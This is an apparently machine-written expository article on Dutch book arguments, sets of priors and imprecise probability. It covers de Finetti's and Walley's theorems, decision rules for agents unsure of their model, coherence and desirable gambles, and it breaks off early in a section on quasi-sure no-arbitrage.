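# Sets of priors, sure loss and quasi-sure no-arbitrage: when an AI agent that is unsure of its own model can be exploited by bookmakers

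## What are a sure loss, a set of priors and the prices it implies?

A Dutch book is a collection of bets that an agent would accept one at a time but that together lose it money whatever happens. Philosophers and statisticians have used the idea since the 1920s to test theories of rational belief, on the grounds that if an agent's beliefs leave it open to a Dutch book, something is wrong with those beliefs or with how it acts on them. The classical result concerns an agent that assigns a single probability to each event. Many agents, human and artificial, instead have several models of the world that disagree, and the evidence does not settle which is right. Such an agent can keep all the models that the evidence has not ruled out and reason with a set of probability distributions. Whether a bookmaker can then exploit it depends on the prices at which it will trade and on how it chooses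 when its models rank the options differently.

The agent's opponent is a bookie, who offers it bets and knows no more than it does about how things will turn out. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, imagines a cunning bettor who knows the agent's advertised odds but nothing about the world that the agent doesn't know. This restriction matters because an insider can take money from anybody. The bookie and the agent trade gambles, which are payoffs in money that depend on something uncertain. The simplest gamble is a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't.

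The theory also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to the agent however many it already has. Without that assumption, bets that are acceptable on their own can be unacceptable together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of a person who has four dollars and needs two for the bus. This person might risk two dollars on either of two bets, but not four dollars on both.

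### De Finetti's theorem

In the standard version, which the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti published in 1937, the agent puts one price on each gamble and trades at that price in whichever direction its opponent chooses. In Wheeler's *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability*, an agent that names a price m for a gamble X must accept the payoff c(X − m) for any number c that the opponent picks. The agent buys c units of X at price m if c is positive, and sells them if c is negative. For example, if the agent prices a ticket that pays €1 if an event occurs at €0.70, it must be willing to buy the ticket for €0.70, or to sell it for €0.70 and owe €1 if the event occurs.

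Suppose the agent prices a $1 ticket on some event H at $0.60 and a $1 ticket on not-H at $0.50. The bookie sells it one of each. The agent pays $1.10 and collects $1, because exactly one ticket must win, so it loses $0.10 whatever happens. If the prices were $0.40 and $0.50, the bookie would buy both tickets for $0.90 and collect $1, and the agent would again lose $0.10. Both are examples of a sure loss, which is a combination of accepted bets that loses at least some fixed amount in every outcome, including any to which the agent gives probability zero.

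By de Finetti's theorem, the agent avoids sure loss exactly when a single assignment of probabilities to the outcomes makes every price equal to the expected payoff of its gamble. For tickets that pay $1 if they win, this means that the prices obey the ordinary laws of probability. No price is negative, a ticket certain to win costs $1, and a ticket on "A or B", where A and B cannot both happen, costs as much as a ticket on A plus a ticket on B.

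The first half of the proof shows that prices cannot produce a sure loss if they are expectations under a probability p. Each bet c(X − m) then has expected value zero under p, and so does any sum of such bets, whereas a sum that was negative in every outcome would have a negative expected value. For the other half, suppose there are finitely many outcomes, and plot each one as a point whose coordinates are the gambles' payoffs in that outcome. The expectations that probabilities can produce fill the solid shape spanned by those points. Prices that match no probability lie outside the shape, so a flat surface can separate them from it, and the tilt of that surface gives the stakes c that produce the loss. With tickets on H and not-H, the two outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the shape is the line segment joining them. The coordinates of every point on the segment add up to 1,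 but the prices (0.60, 0.50) add up to 1.10, so they lie off it.

### Why a sure loss counts as a fault

An agent that pays $0.10 for a ticket on H loses money if H turns out false, but that alone doesn't make it irrational. Paying $1.10 for a certain dollar is different because the loss follows from the agent's own prices. The bookie can arrange it without knowing anything about H, and the agent could have worked it out in advance. Frank Ramsey, who had the idea before de Finetti, thought such an agent was absurd because its choices would depend on how someone presented the options. For example, it values a certain dollar at $1, but values two tickets that together guarantee a dollar at $1.10.

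Critics reply that the loss is only hypothetical. The agent can refuse to bet, it may never meet a bookie able to exploit it, and a bookie who took the other side of the same bets would give it a sure gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts these points but locates the fault in how the agent evaluates bets, whether or not it loses money. That defence works only if the agent's beliefs determine which bets it ought to find acceptable.

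### Smith's two prices

De Finetti's scheme assumes, in the wording of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix*, that an agent that is unwilling to buy a bet at a particular price must be happy to sell it at that price. Cedric Smith, a British statistician, questioned this assumption in 1961. Someone who knows little about an event may be unwilling either to buy a ticket on it for $0.50 or to sell one at that price. In Smith's scheme the agent names the highest price at which it will buy and the lowest at which it will sell, and at prices between the two it may do neither. Peter Williams independently proposed the same extension in the 1970s. *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* (Halpern, 2018) compares the two prices to the bid and ask prices of a stock market. De Finetti's agent is the special case in which they are equal.

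Bradley (2012), in *Dutch Book Arguments and Imprecise Probabilities*, shows that an agent can face a sure loss if refusing to buy a bet means being willing to sell it. An urn holds 100 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 70 are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. A very cautious agent will pay nothing for a ticket that pays $1 on yellow, or for one on blue, since either color may be absent. Under the assumption, refusing the yellow ticket at $0.10 commits the agent to the opposite bet, paying $0.90 for a ticket on not-yellow. The same goes for not-blue. The agent will also gladly pay $0.60 for a ticket on not-red, since 70 of the 100 marbles are not red. The three tickets cost $2.40 in total. Exactly two of them win whichever marble is drawn, so the agent gets back $2 and loses $0.40.

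Without that assumption, the Dutch book fails. For all the agent knows, 70 of the marbles are yellow, so it turns down the not-yellow ticket at $0.90. If it were forced to take a side at every price, it would have to price like de Finetti's agent to avoid a sure loss. Bradley replies that forced choices are poor evidence of belief. For example, an agent forced to use only the prices 0 and 1 can avoid a Dutch book only by pricing as if it already knew which events were true.

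De Finetti was not persuaded, and in 1962 he and the American statistician Leonard Savage replied with an example, retold in Vicig and Seidenfeld's *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision* (2011). An agent may buy any of 200 tickets. A hundred of them pay €100 if an event A occurs and cost €1, €2 and so on up to €100. The other hundred have the same prices and pay €100 if A does not occur. An agent with a single probability of 0.63 for A buys 63 tickets on A and 37 against. If an agent whose probability for A ranges from 0.53 to 0.73 judges the tickets one at a time, it buys only 53 on A and 27 against, and it ends up €90 worse off than the first agent whether or not A occurs.

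The €90 comes from the ten tickets on each side that the second agent left out. Together, those twenty tickets cost €910 and return €1,000 for certain. But when all 200 tickets are offered at once, Smith's scheme doesn't require the agent to judge them one by one, and as a package the twenty are a sure gain. Vicig and Seidenfeld reject the ticket-by-ticket reading for much this reason. The complaint is stronger when bets arrive one after another, as in a pair of bets that the philosopher Adam Elga made famous.

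De Finetti and Savage also argued, by analogy, that a range of probabilities is a sign that the agent has not finished working out its opinion. Someone who knows only the longest and shortest sides of a triangle can only place its area within a range, but the area itself has a single value. The analogy is fair when the agent has a precise opinion that it has not yet worked out. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that the interesting case is the one in which even perfect introspection would not produce a single number.

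Smith (1977), in *The Analogy between Decision and Inference*, described his 1961 paper as relaxing Savage's assumptions "without greatly affecting the final results". That seems right for prices but less obviously right for choice, because an agent with two prices needs an additional rule to choose.

### The set of priors and its prices

An agent unsure which of its models is right is in the position Levi described. Suppose it must bet on whether a process ends in outcome H. One of its models gives H a probability of 0.10 and the other gives 0.80. Both fit the data so far, and the agent has no grounds for weighting one against the other, so it does not rule out any probability of H from 0.10 to 0.80. This collection of probability distributions is its set of priors, written 𝒫 and also called a credal set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares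 the agent's state of belief to a whole committee, each of whose members has a precise opinion.

Halpern uses a coin of unknown bias to give one reason not to split the difference and use 0.45. An agent that assigns heads a probability of one half, and treats the tosses as independent, must be more than 99.9 per cent sure that a million tosses will bring between 498,000 and 502,000 heads, even though it knows nothing about the coin. A defender of single probabilities can avoid this by putting a probability distribution over the possible biases, but must then choose the distribution. Bradley objects that treating the possibilities as equally likely assumes something about the set-up that the agent doesn't know. The choice of number can also determine which action the agent takes. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) gives an example with six options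 in which the best one changes twice as the probability of heads moves from 0.28 to 0.70.

The set yields prices as follows. Each prior p gives a gamble f an expected value E_p(f). The lower expectation of f is the smallest of these values across the set, and the upper expectation is the largest. (For infinite sets, read greatest lower bound and least upper bound.) Take a gamble that pays a if H happens and b if it doesn't. A prior that gives H probability p values it at pa + (1 − p)b, which changes in a straight line as p changes, so the extremes sit at the two ends of the range:

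lower expectation = the smaller of 0.10a + 0.90b and 0.80a + 0.20b.

For the $1 ticket on H, the lower expectation is $0.10 and the upper is $0.80. Under a prior that gives H probability p, buying the ticket at a price x has an expected gain of p − x, which is zero or more under every prior only if x is at most $0.10. Selling at x has an expected gain of x − p, which is zero or more under every prior only if x is at least $0.80. The agent therefore buys a ticket on H for up to $0.10 and sells one for $0.80 or more. At $0.50, the expected gain ranges from −$0.40 to +$0.30 for buying and from −$0.30 to +$0.40 for selling.

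The agent's buying price for the ticket on not-H is $0.20, which is $1 minus its selling price for H, and its selling price is $0.90, which is $1 minus its buying price for H. If the bookie sells the agent both tickets at the agent's highest buying prices, the agent pays $0.30 for a guaranteed $1, so the two-ticket book doesn't make the agent lose money. Peter Walley later worked out exactly when prices of this kind are safe in general.

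These prices depend only on the two ends of the range, but whether the set includes the probabilities in between can affect which options the agent may choose. Levi required the set to include all of them. Bradley disagrees, because someone who knows that a coin is strongly biased, but not which way, can rule out a probability of one half and should be free to leave it out of the set.

With only two outcomes, the range for H fixes the ends of the set, but with three, the ranges for individual events may not be enough. Halpern compares two bags of 100 marbles in three colors. The first has at most 50 blue and at most 50 yellow, and the second has equal numbers of blue and yellow. Every event has the same lower and upper probability for both bags. But a gamble that pays $1 on blue and costs $1 on yellow has an expected value anywhere from −$0.50 to +$0.50 for the first bag and exactly zero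 for the second. Two agents can agree on the price of every ticket and still disagree about a combination of tickets, which is why the theory takes gambles rather than events as its basic objects.

### Four rules for choosing

An agent with one prior picks the option with the highest expected value. If an agent has a set of priors that rank the options differently, it can't apply this rule, and there are four competing alternatives.

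The unanimity rule comes from the economist Truman Bewley. His *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986) assumes that an agent gives up the status quo only for an alternative it prefers. In the form used here, the agent leaves its present position only for a change that has no expected loss under any prior. *Knightian uncertainty and expected utility theory* (2000) states Bewley's condition more strictly, requiring the alternative to be clearly better under every distribution. The two versions differ only when the smallest expected gain across the priors is exactly zero, as with a ticket on H at exactly $0.10.

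Under the worst-case rule, also known as maxmin or Γ-maximin, the agent chooses the option whose lower expectation is highest. Troffaes describes this as the best one can do in a game against nature, where nature picks the least favourable prior.

Maximality and E-admissibility narrow down the options but may leave more than one. Maximality permits an option unless some single alternative has higher expected utility under every prior. E-admissibility, Levi's rule, permits an option if it has the highest expected utility, or ties for the highest, under at least one prior. According to *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020), both rules reduce to maximising expected utility when the set contains a single prior, but are otherwise fundamentally different.

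Each rule allows the following for one ticket on H, when the agent starts with no ticket and can buy, sell or do nothing.

| Bookie's offer | Unanimity | Worst-case | Maximality | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy or sell at $0.05 | buy | buy | buy | buy |
| Buy or sell at $0.50 | do nothing | do nothing | any of the three | any of the three |
| Buy at $0.40 or sell at $0.50, one deal only | do nothing | do nothing | any of the three | buy or sell |

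At $0.05, buying has the highest expected value under every prior, so all the rules select it. At $0.50, buying is best under some priors and selling is best under others. Doing nothing is E-admissible at that price only because the set contains the prior 0.50, under which all three options have an expected value of zero. Under E-admissibility, an agent whose set contained only the two original models, 0.10 and 0.80, would have to buy or sell.

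In the last row, doing nothing is maximal but not E-admissible. If the probability of H is 0.45 or more, buying at $0.40 has an expected gain of at least $0.05, and if it is less than 0.45, selling at $0.50 has an expected gain of more than $0.05. So doing nothing is not the best option under any prior. But maximality compares options two at a time, and neither deal beats doing nothing under every prior, because buying loses on average if H has probability 0.10 and selling loses on average if it has probability 0.80.

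Troffaes proves that every E-admissible option is also maximal, once the agent has discarded options that another option matches or beats in every outcome. In his six-option example, the worst-case rule selects a guaranteed payment of 2.35, the one option that is maximal but not E-admissible. He also points out that maximality and E-admissibility permit fewer options as the set of priors shrinks, while the worst-case rule usually picks a single option even when the agent is completely ignorant.

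One argument for the worst-case rule is that it fits how many people bet. With the urn of 30 red marbles and 70 blue or yellow, people tend to prefer a ticket on red to a ticket on blue, and a ticket on "blue or yellow" to a ticket on "red or yellow". No single probability supports both preferences, since the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the reverse. The worst-case rule supports both, because the lower expectation is $0.30 for red and $0 for blue in the first choice, and $0.70 for "blue or yellow" and $0.30 for "red or yellow" in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on imprecise probabilities says that some experiments have found the pattern less common than its reputation suggests.

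"Any of the three" in the table means that the agent can't rank the options. If it were indifferent between them, a small improvement to one would make it prefer that one. But when the purchase price drops from $0.50 to $0.49, the agent still can't rank buying against doing nothing, because the expected gain from buying still ranges from −$0.39 to +$0.31, depending on the prior.

The unanimity and worst-case columns match in every row only because the agent starts without a ticket. Suppose it already owns a ticket on H and the bookie offers $0.50 for it. Under the worst-case rule the agent sells, because $0.50 is more than the ticket's lower expectation of $0.10. Under the unanimity rule it keeps the ticket, because selling loses $0.30 in expectation under the prior that gives H a probability of 0.80, and it won't sell for less than $0.80. So at $0.50 the worst-case agent ends up without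 a ticket whether or not it started with one, while the unanimity agent doesn't trade in either case.

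## When are an agent's prices safe in a single round of betting?

The agent whose probability for H ranges from 0.10 to 0.80 was not harmed when the bookie sold it tickets on both H and not-H, but two tickets are an easy case. A bookie can choose from a long list of gambles, buy some, sell others and decide how much of each to trade. To cover all this, we describe the agent by a list of gambles f₁, …, fₙ and, for each fᵢ, the most it will pay, bᵢ. The same list covers selling, because selling a ticket on H for $0.80 is the same as paying −$0.80 for a gamble that pays −$1 if H happens. Peter Walley, who developed the theory in detail in a 1991 book, called a list of buying prices a lower prevision.

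The bookie picks a stake λᵢ for each gamble, and in outcome ω the agent's net payoff is

λ₁[f₁(ω) − b₁] + … + λₙ[fₙ(ω) − bₙ].

The stakes can't be negative, because the agent has only agreed to buy at these prices, while de Finetti's agent had to sell at them too. The prices avoid sure loss if, for every choice of stakes, this sum is zero or more in at least one outcome.

### Walley's theorem

Suppose there are finitely many outcomes. A list of buying prices avoids sure loss if and only if at least one probability distribution p gives every gamble an expected value no lower than its price:

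E_p(fᵢ) ≥ bᵢ for every i.

Nobody has to believe p. It only has to exist.

As an example of unsafe prices, suppose that exactly one of three outcomes, A, B and C, will happen. The agent will pay up to $0.40 for a $1 ticket on A, $0.40 for one on B and $0.30 for one on C. A suitable p would have to give A and B probabilities of at least 0.40 each and C at least 0.30, but these add up to 1.10, so no such p exists. The bookie can sell the agent one ticket of each kind for a total of $1.10, and the agent will get back exactly $1 whichever outcome happens.

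Paying a little less than its maximum prices wouldn't protect the agent. Miranda (2012), in *Coherent lower previsions*, prices tickets on the winner of a tennis tournament at 0.45, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.05, which add up to 1.05. If the agent pays 0.01 less for each ticket, it still spends 1.01 on tickets that together return exactly 1.

A sure loss is harder to spot when the gambles are not simple tickets. Miranda, in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, describes Jack, a game-show contestant who will draw a ball from an urn. Three prizes depend on its color:

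| | Green | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prize | €10,000 | €5,000 | €0 |
| Second prize | €0 | €5,000 | €9,000 |
| Third prize | €2,000 | €3,000 | €4,000 |

Jack pays €5,000 for the first prize and €5,500 for the second. Each price is well within the range of what its prize might pay. But he has spent €10,500, and the two prizes together return €10,000 on green or red and €9,000 on black.

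Half of the theorem's proof works as it did for de Finetti. If some p satisfies the condition, every sum of the bets fᵢ − bᵢ with non-negative stakes has an expected value of zero or more under p, so the sum can't be negative in every outcome.

The other half uses a separating hyperplane, as de Finetti's theorem does. With m outcomes, plot each net payoff as a point with m coordinates, one for each outcome. Let G be the set of all net payoffs that the bookie can produce by choosing stakes. It contains the origin, because the bookie can set every stake to zero, and it is convex, because an average of two lists of stakes is another list of stakes. Let N be the set of points whose coordinates are all negative, which is also convex. These are the sure losses. If the prices avoid sure loss, G and N have no point in common, so a flat surface separates them. This means that there are m numbers p,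 not all zero, and a constant c such that

p·x ≥ c for every x in G, and p·y ≤ c for every y in N.

The constant c must be zero. It can't be positive because G contains the origin, and it can't be negative because N contains points as close to the origin as we like. The coordinates of p can't be negative either. If one were, a point in N with a huge loss in that outcome and tiny losses elsewhere would make p·y positive. Since the coordinates are also not all zero, dividing them by their total gives a probability distribution. Each single bet fᵢ − bᵢ belongs to G, so its expected value under p is at least zero, which means E_p(fᵢ) ≥ bᵢ.

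De Finetti's theorem is the special case in which the agent buys and sells at the same price m, so p must give the gamble an expected value of exactly m. Walley's result also holds for infinitely many outcomes if the payoffs are bounded, although p may then be only finitely additive.

### Finding the bookie's stakes

The theorem doesn't tell the bookie which bets to offer, but a standard computation does. Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2018), in *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss*, write the test as a linear programme, which is a problem of minimising or maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. With gᵢ = fᵢ − bᵢ for the agent's net payoff from one unit of each bet, the problem is to

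minimise α, subject to λ₁g₁(ω) + … + λₙgₙ(ω) ≤ α in every outcome ω, with every λᵢ ≥ 0.

The agent can gain at most α. Stakes of zero give α = 0, so the minimum is never above zero, and the prices are safe if it is zero. If some stakes make α negative, the bookie can use them to guarantee that the agent loses. For the tickets on A, B and C, stakes of 1 each give α = −$0.10, and stakes of 100 each give −$10. The bookie can keep raising the stakes, so there is no minimum, and an algorithm can stop as soon as it finds a negative value.

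Every linear programme has a dual, a second linear programme with one unknown for each constraint of the original. Here the constraints correspond to outcomes, so the dual's unknowns are numbers p(ω). They must be non-negative, add up to 1 and give every gᵢ an expected value of zero or more, which makes p the probability distribution in Walley's theorem. The agent can also start by searching for p, with one constraint for each of its prices. If no such p exists, the dual unknowns for those constraints are the bookie's stakes.

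Either answer is easy to verify. A suitable p proves that no choice of stakes produces a sure loss, and anyone can confirm a sure loss by adding up the payoffs. If there is an outcome in which none of the bets loses, no computation is needed, because a p that puts all its probability on that outcome proves the prices safe. For large problems, Nakharutai and colleagues found that their improved version of one algorithm, the primal-dual method, ran at least three times as fast as the two alternatives they tested. The bookie needs only the agent's prices to run this computation, so the agent can run it first.

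### Coherence and natural extension

Prices can avoid sure loss and still be inconsistent with each other. Suppose the agent will pay up to $0.10 for a ticket on H and sell one for $0.80, but will pay only $0.10 for a ticket on not-H. These prices are safe, since a probability of 0.50 for H is consistent with all three. When the agent sells a ticket on H for $0.80, it loses $0.20 if H happens and gains $0.80 if it doesn't. Buying a ticket on not-H for $0.20 would have the same result, but the agent refuses to do so. Its choice therefore depends on how the bet is described, which Ramsey found absurd.

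Coherence rules this out. Prices are coherent if no combination of the agent's bets commits it to paying more for a gamble than the price it has named. Formally, for every gamble f₀ on the list and all non-negative stakes, the quantity

λ₁[f₁(ω) − b₁] + … + λₙ[fₙ(ω) − bₙ] − λ₀[f₀(ω) − b₀]

must be zero or more in at least one outcome. As *Convex Imprecise Previsions* describes the difference, avoiding sure loss involves only bets in favour of the gambles, while coherence also allows at most one bet against a gamble. In the example, let f₀ be the ticket on not-H, at $0.10, and let the only other bet be the sale of H at $0.80. With stakes of 1, the quantity is −$0.10 whether or not H happens, so the prices are incoherent. Without this further condition, an agent could refuse to pay $0.50 for a gamble that always returns at least $1.

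Natural extension corrects incoherent prices and also prices gambles that were not on the list. The natural extension of a gamble f is the highest price α at which buying f is at least as good, in every outcome, as some combination of bets that the agent already accepts. For not-H this price is $0.20, because buying not-H at $0.20 has the same result in every outcome as selling H at $0.80, which the agent already accepts.

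If Jack lowers his price for the second prize to €4,000, his prices become coherent. He would then accept a fifth of the second prize for €800, which would leave him €800 down on green, €200 up on red and €1,000 up on black. Buying the third prize for €2,800 would leave him €800 down on green, €200 up on red and €1,200 up on black, which is at least as good on every colour. His existing prices therefore commit him to paying €2,800 for the third prize.

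His two prices don't commit him to paying more than €2,800 for the third prize. They are compatible with an urn of 20 per cent green balls and 80 per cent red, which gives the first prize an expected value of €6,000, the second €4,000 and the third exactly €2,800. In general, natural extension gives f its smallest expected value over M, the set of probability distributions p that satisfy E_p(fᵢ) ≥ bᵢ for every i in the list.

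This can be derived from Walley's theorem. The natural extension can't exceed E_p(f) for any p in M, because the combination of bets that justifies it has an expected value of zero or more under p. If the agent also offered to sell f at a price α below the smallest of these expected values, the sale would have a negative expected value under every p in M, so by the theorem the enlarged list would lead to a sure loss. That loss must involve the new sale, because the original list was safe. Dividing the stakes by the amount of f sold and moving the sale to the other side of the inequality gives a combination of the agent's original bets that pays less than buying f at α in every outcome, so the agent was already committed to paying α.

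Coherent prices are exactly the lower expectations of a set of priors. If prices are coherent, natural extension leaves them unchanged, so each price is the smallest expected value of its gamble under the distributions in M. Conversely, if each bᵢ is the lower expectation of fᵢ under some set of priors 𝒫, then every prior in 𝒫 is in M. The smallest expected value of fᵢ under M is therefore at most bᵢ, because M contains 𝒫, and at least bᵢ, by the definition of M. Natural extension thus leaves each bᵢ unchanged, so the prices are coherent.

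A coherent system of prices for all gambles corresponds to exactly one closed convex set of distributions. A set that isn't convex gives the same prices as the convex set formed by adding all mixtures of its distributions.

When no distribution satisfies the list, the prices have no natural extension. *n-Monotone exact functionals* (2008) gives three equivalent conditions: a natural extension exists, the prices avoid sure loss, and M is non-empty. If the prices allow a sure loss, a bookie can multiply it until it is worse, in every outcome, than paying a million dollars for a single ticket. Since the agent's prices commit it to accepting that loss, they also commit it to buying the ticket, much as a contradiction in logic implies every statement.

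Coherence is still a weak requirement. An agent that will pay up to each gamble's worst possible payoff, and no more, has coherent prices whatever its evidence. Walley thought coherence was too weak to characterise rational reasoning fully, and Miranda defends it as a necessary condition.

### Desirable gambles and partial loss

*Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (Zaffalon and Miranda, 2015) explains that Williams derived both prices and probabilities from a simpler question, whether the agent would accept a given gamble with all its gains and losses. Few people noticed this work until Walley built on it. Williams's and Walley's theories essentially coincide when there are finitely many outcomes.

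Four axioms govern the set of gambles that the agent finds desirable, in the version given by Miranda and Zaffalon (2022), in *Nonlinear desirability theory*:

- A gamble that never loses and gains in at least one outcome is desirable.
- The gamble that pays zero in every outcome is not desirable.
- If f and g are desirable, so is f + g.
- If f is desirable, so is every positive multiple of f.

The agent's buying price for f is the least upper bound of the amounts c for which f − c is desirable.

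With two outcomes, this theory can be drawn by plotting each gamble as a point (a, b), where a is what it pays if H happens and b is what it pays otherwise. For an agent certain that a coin is fair, *SOS for bounded rationality* (2017) shows the acceptable gambles as the half-plane a + b ≥ 0. If this agent also accepted (−2, 0.5), a bookie could add (1.25, −1.25), which the agent already accepts, and the agent would lose 0.75 either way. For the agent with the range 0.10 to 0.80, the acceptable gambles form a narrower wedge. One edge runs from the origin through (0.90, −0.10), which is a ticket on H bought for $0.10, and the other through (−0.20, 0.80), which is a ticket on H sold for $0.80. As the set of priors grows, the wedge shrinks towards the gambles that never lose.

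Gambles on the edge of the wedge have an expected value of exactly zero under some prior, and the agent's prices don't determine whether it accepts them. Suppose the agent is betting on a coin and all its priors give probability zero to the coin landing on its edge. The bookie asks for a free ticket that pays $1 if that happens. Giving the ticket away has an expected loss of zero under every prior, so the unanimity rule, in the form used here, allows it. But the agent can't gain anything, and it loses $1 if the coin lands on its edge. This is a partial loss, which is a combination of accepted bets that never gains and loses in at least one outcome. It isn't a sure loss, because the agent breaks even on heads and tails.

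Williams's axioms forbid partial losses. If giving away the ticket were desirable, the agent could add the gamble of receiving the same ticket for free, which is desirable because it never loses and might gain. The two cancel, so the zero gamble would be desirable, which contradicts the second axiom. Couso and Moral (2009), in *Sets of Desirable Gambles and Credal Sets*, distinguish desirable gambles from "almost desirable" ones, which become desirable with any added positive payment, however small. Giving away the ticket is almost desirable. An agent's set of priors determines which gambles are almost desirable, but not which gambles on the boundary of that set are desirable.

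### Do acceptable bets add up?

Both Walley's theorem and Williams's axioms assume that bets acceptable one at a time are also acceptable together. The 2013 article *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* makes this a separate premise, under which an agent that ought to pay x for one bet and y for another ought to pay x + y for the pair. Philosophers call this the package principle.

Under the unanimity rule, the principle holds because expected values add. If neither bet X nor bet Y has an expected loss under any prior in the set, then E_p(X + Y) = E_p(X) + E_p(Y) ≥ 0 for every p in the set. This requires that money have a constant value to the agent and that the agent use the same set of priors to evaluate both bets.

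The principle fails for bets that a rule only permits. Suppose the agent with the range 0.10 to 0.80 uses maximality. If the only alternative is to do nothing, it may buy a ticket on H for $0.60, because it expects a gain if H has probability 0.80. It may also buy a ticket on not-H for $0.60, because it expects a gain if H has probability 0.10. Together the tickets cost $1.20 and return $1 whether or not H is true. No single prior favours both purchases, and the agent would refuse the two tickets if they were offered as a pair.

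The philosopher Frederic Schick objected to the principle in general. He argued that the value of two things together need not be the sum of their separate values, so an agent can price the whole package, see that it loses and turn it down. In *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, Armendt replies that the most natural reason for valuing a package at less than the sum of its parts is a special fear of compounded losses. An agent with that fear should also object to doubling the stake on a single bet, so it is really rejecting the assumption that betting rates don't depend on the size of the stakes. This reply seems right for the agent here, who values every extra dollar equally. Miranda gives Jack €50,000 of earlier winnings to make the same assumption plausible, since it holds for money only when the stakes are small compared with what the agent already has.

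Armendt admits that his reply doesn't cover packages worth more than the sum of their parts, though he has trouble finding convincing examples. A set of priors often produces such packages. The agent with the range 0.10 to 0.80 pays at most $0.10 for H and $0.20 for not-H, but it will pay $1 for the pair. De Finetti's agent would lose $0.70 at these prices, because the bookie could buy the parts from it for $0.30 and sell them back as a pair for $1. The agent with two prices avoids this loss because it won't sell the parts that cheaply.

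Wolfgang Schwarz raises a different worry, that bets can interfere with one another. An agent that has staked a large sum on buying no more bets today has good reason to refuse the next one, however attractive it is. More generally, an agent that cares about the net result of all its bets may have no reason to accept each bet that looks good in isolation. The first problem does limit the theory, which assumes that accepting a bet doesn't affect the outcomes of other bets. The second doesn't arise under the unanimity rule. If the agent already holds a position Z, adding X changes its expected value under p from E_p(Z) to E_p(Z) + E_p(X). The change doesn't depend on Z, so the agent reaches the same decision whether it considers the new bet alone or together with everything it owns.

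For an agent that doesn't value money linearly, Miranda and Zaffalon replace the axioms about sums and multiples with a more general rule for which bets follow from others. For example, an agent with a utility function u can combine the bets f and g into u⁻¹(u(f) + u(g)) instead of f + g. But "sure loss" then covers only losses that follow by the agent's own rule, and some of the rules they allow are very weak. Under one of them, accepting a bet commits the agent only to bets that pay at least as much in every outcome. Such an agent could buy tickets on H and not-H at $0.60 each and still count as avoiding sure loss, even though the bookie who sold it both would make $0.20 for certain.

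### What a set of priors guarantees

Suppose an agent has any non-empty set of priors 𝒫 and follows the unanimity rule. Every bet it accepts has an expected value of zero or more under every prior in 𝒫, so by Walley's theorem the agent is safe from sure loss in a single round of betting.

The proof needs only one prior, so the set doesn't have to be convex. The agent that keeps only its two original models, 0.10 and 0.80, is as safe as one that also includes every value between them. The set doesn't have to contain the truth either. An agent whose priors are all badly wrong may lose money on average, but a bookie who knows no more than the agent can't guarantee that it will lose.

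An agent with a single prior is equally safe, so holding a set of priors adds no protection. A set does let the agent refuse offers between its two prices, where an agent with a single prior would nearly always have to take one side or the other.

The guarantee doesn't extend to every partial loss, where a combination of accepted bets never gains and sometimes loses. The combination's expected value can't be negative under any prior in the set, so every prior must give probability zero to the outcomes in which it loses. The agent is therefore safe from partial loss if each outcome has positive probability under at least one prior. Otherwise, it can protect itself by using Bewley's stricter rule and accepting only bets with a positive expected value under every prior.

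## What is quasi-sure no-arbitrage?

When an agent suffers a partial loss, the bookie on the other side of the bets cannot lose and gains in at least one outcome. Economists call this kind of riskless gain an arbitrage. They usually ask whether a trader who starts with nothing can make such a gain by buying and selling stocks at market prices. The answer depends on which outcomes the trader treats as possible, and if the trader has a set of priors, those priors may differ on which outcomes are possible.

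Suppose a stock costs $100 today and will be worth $120, $100 or $90 tomorrow. The trader can borrow money without interest and sell borrowed shares, so it can hold any number H of shares, positive or negative. If ΔS is the change in the price (20, 0 or −10), the position gains HΔS.

### One model

Under a single probability distribution P, a position H is an arbitrage if HΔS is zero or more with probability one and has some chance of being positive. If P gives all three prices positive probability, there is no arbitrage, because a buyer loses at $90 and a short seller loses at $120. If P rules out $90, buying a share is an arbitrage, since it gains either $20 or nothing.

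The classical theorem restates this in terms of martingale measures, which are probability distributions Q under which the expected change of every traded price is zero. There is no arbitrage under P if and only if some martingale measure has the same null events (events of probability zero) as P. For the stock, if Q gives $120 a probability of q, it must give $90 a probability of 2q so that the expected change, 20q − 10(2q), is zero. That leaves 1 − 3q for $100, so q lies between 0 and 1/3. If all three prices have positive probability under P, any q strictly between 0 and 1/3 works. If $90 has probability zero under P, it must also have probability zero under Q, so q is zero and Q gives $100 a probability of 1. But P gives $120 a positive probability, so the null events don't match.

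Walter Schachermayer's survey *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing* credits the theorem's precise version for finitely many outcomes to Michael Harrison and Stanley Pliska, who worked on it around 1980. The survey traces the idea back to Abner Shimony and John Kemeny, who worked in the tradition of Ramsey and de Finetti. They showed that a family of bets allows no riskless profit exactly when some probability measure prices all of them. The finance theorem and the Dutch book theorem therefore have a common origin, though de Finetti's version requires less of the probability measure. A distribution that gives $100 probability 1 matches today's stock price, which is enough to rule out a sure loss. To rule out arbitrage, the distribution must also give positive probability to every outcome that P allows.

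In 1990 Robert Dalang, Andrew Morton and Walter Willinger extended the theorem to infinitely many outcomes, as long as there are finitely many trading dates.

### Many models and no reference measure

With finitely many outcomes, the classical proof separates the gains that a trader can reach from the payoffs that never lose and sometimes win. The slope of the separating surface gives the probabilities in Q. With infinitely many outcomes, the separation is in an infinite-dimensional space, and the proof must also use P to show that the surface corresponds to a probability distribution. The proof treats two payoffs as the same if they are equal with P-probability one, and the separating surface supplies weights that turn P into Q.

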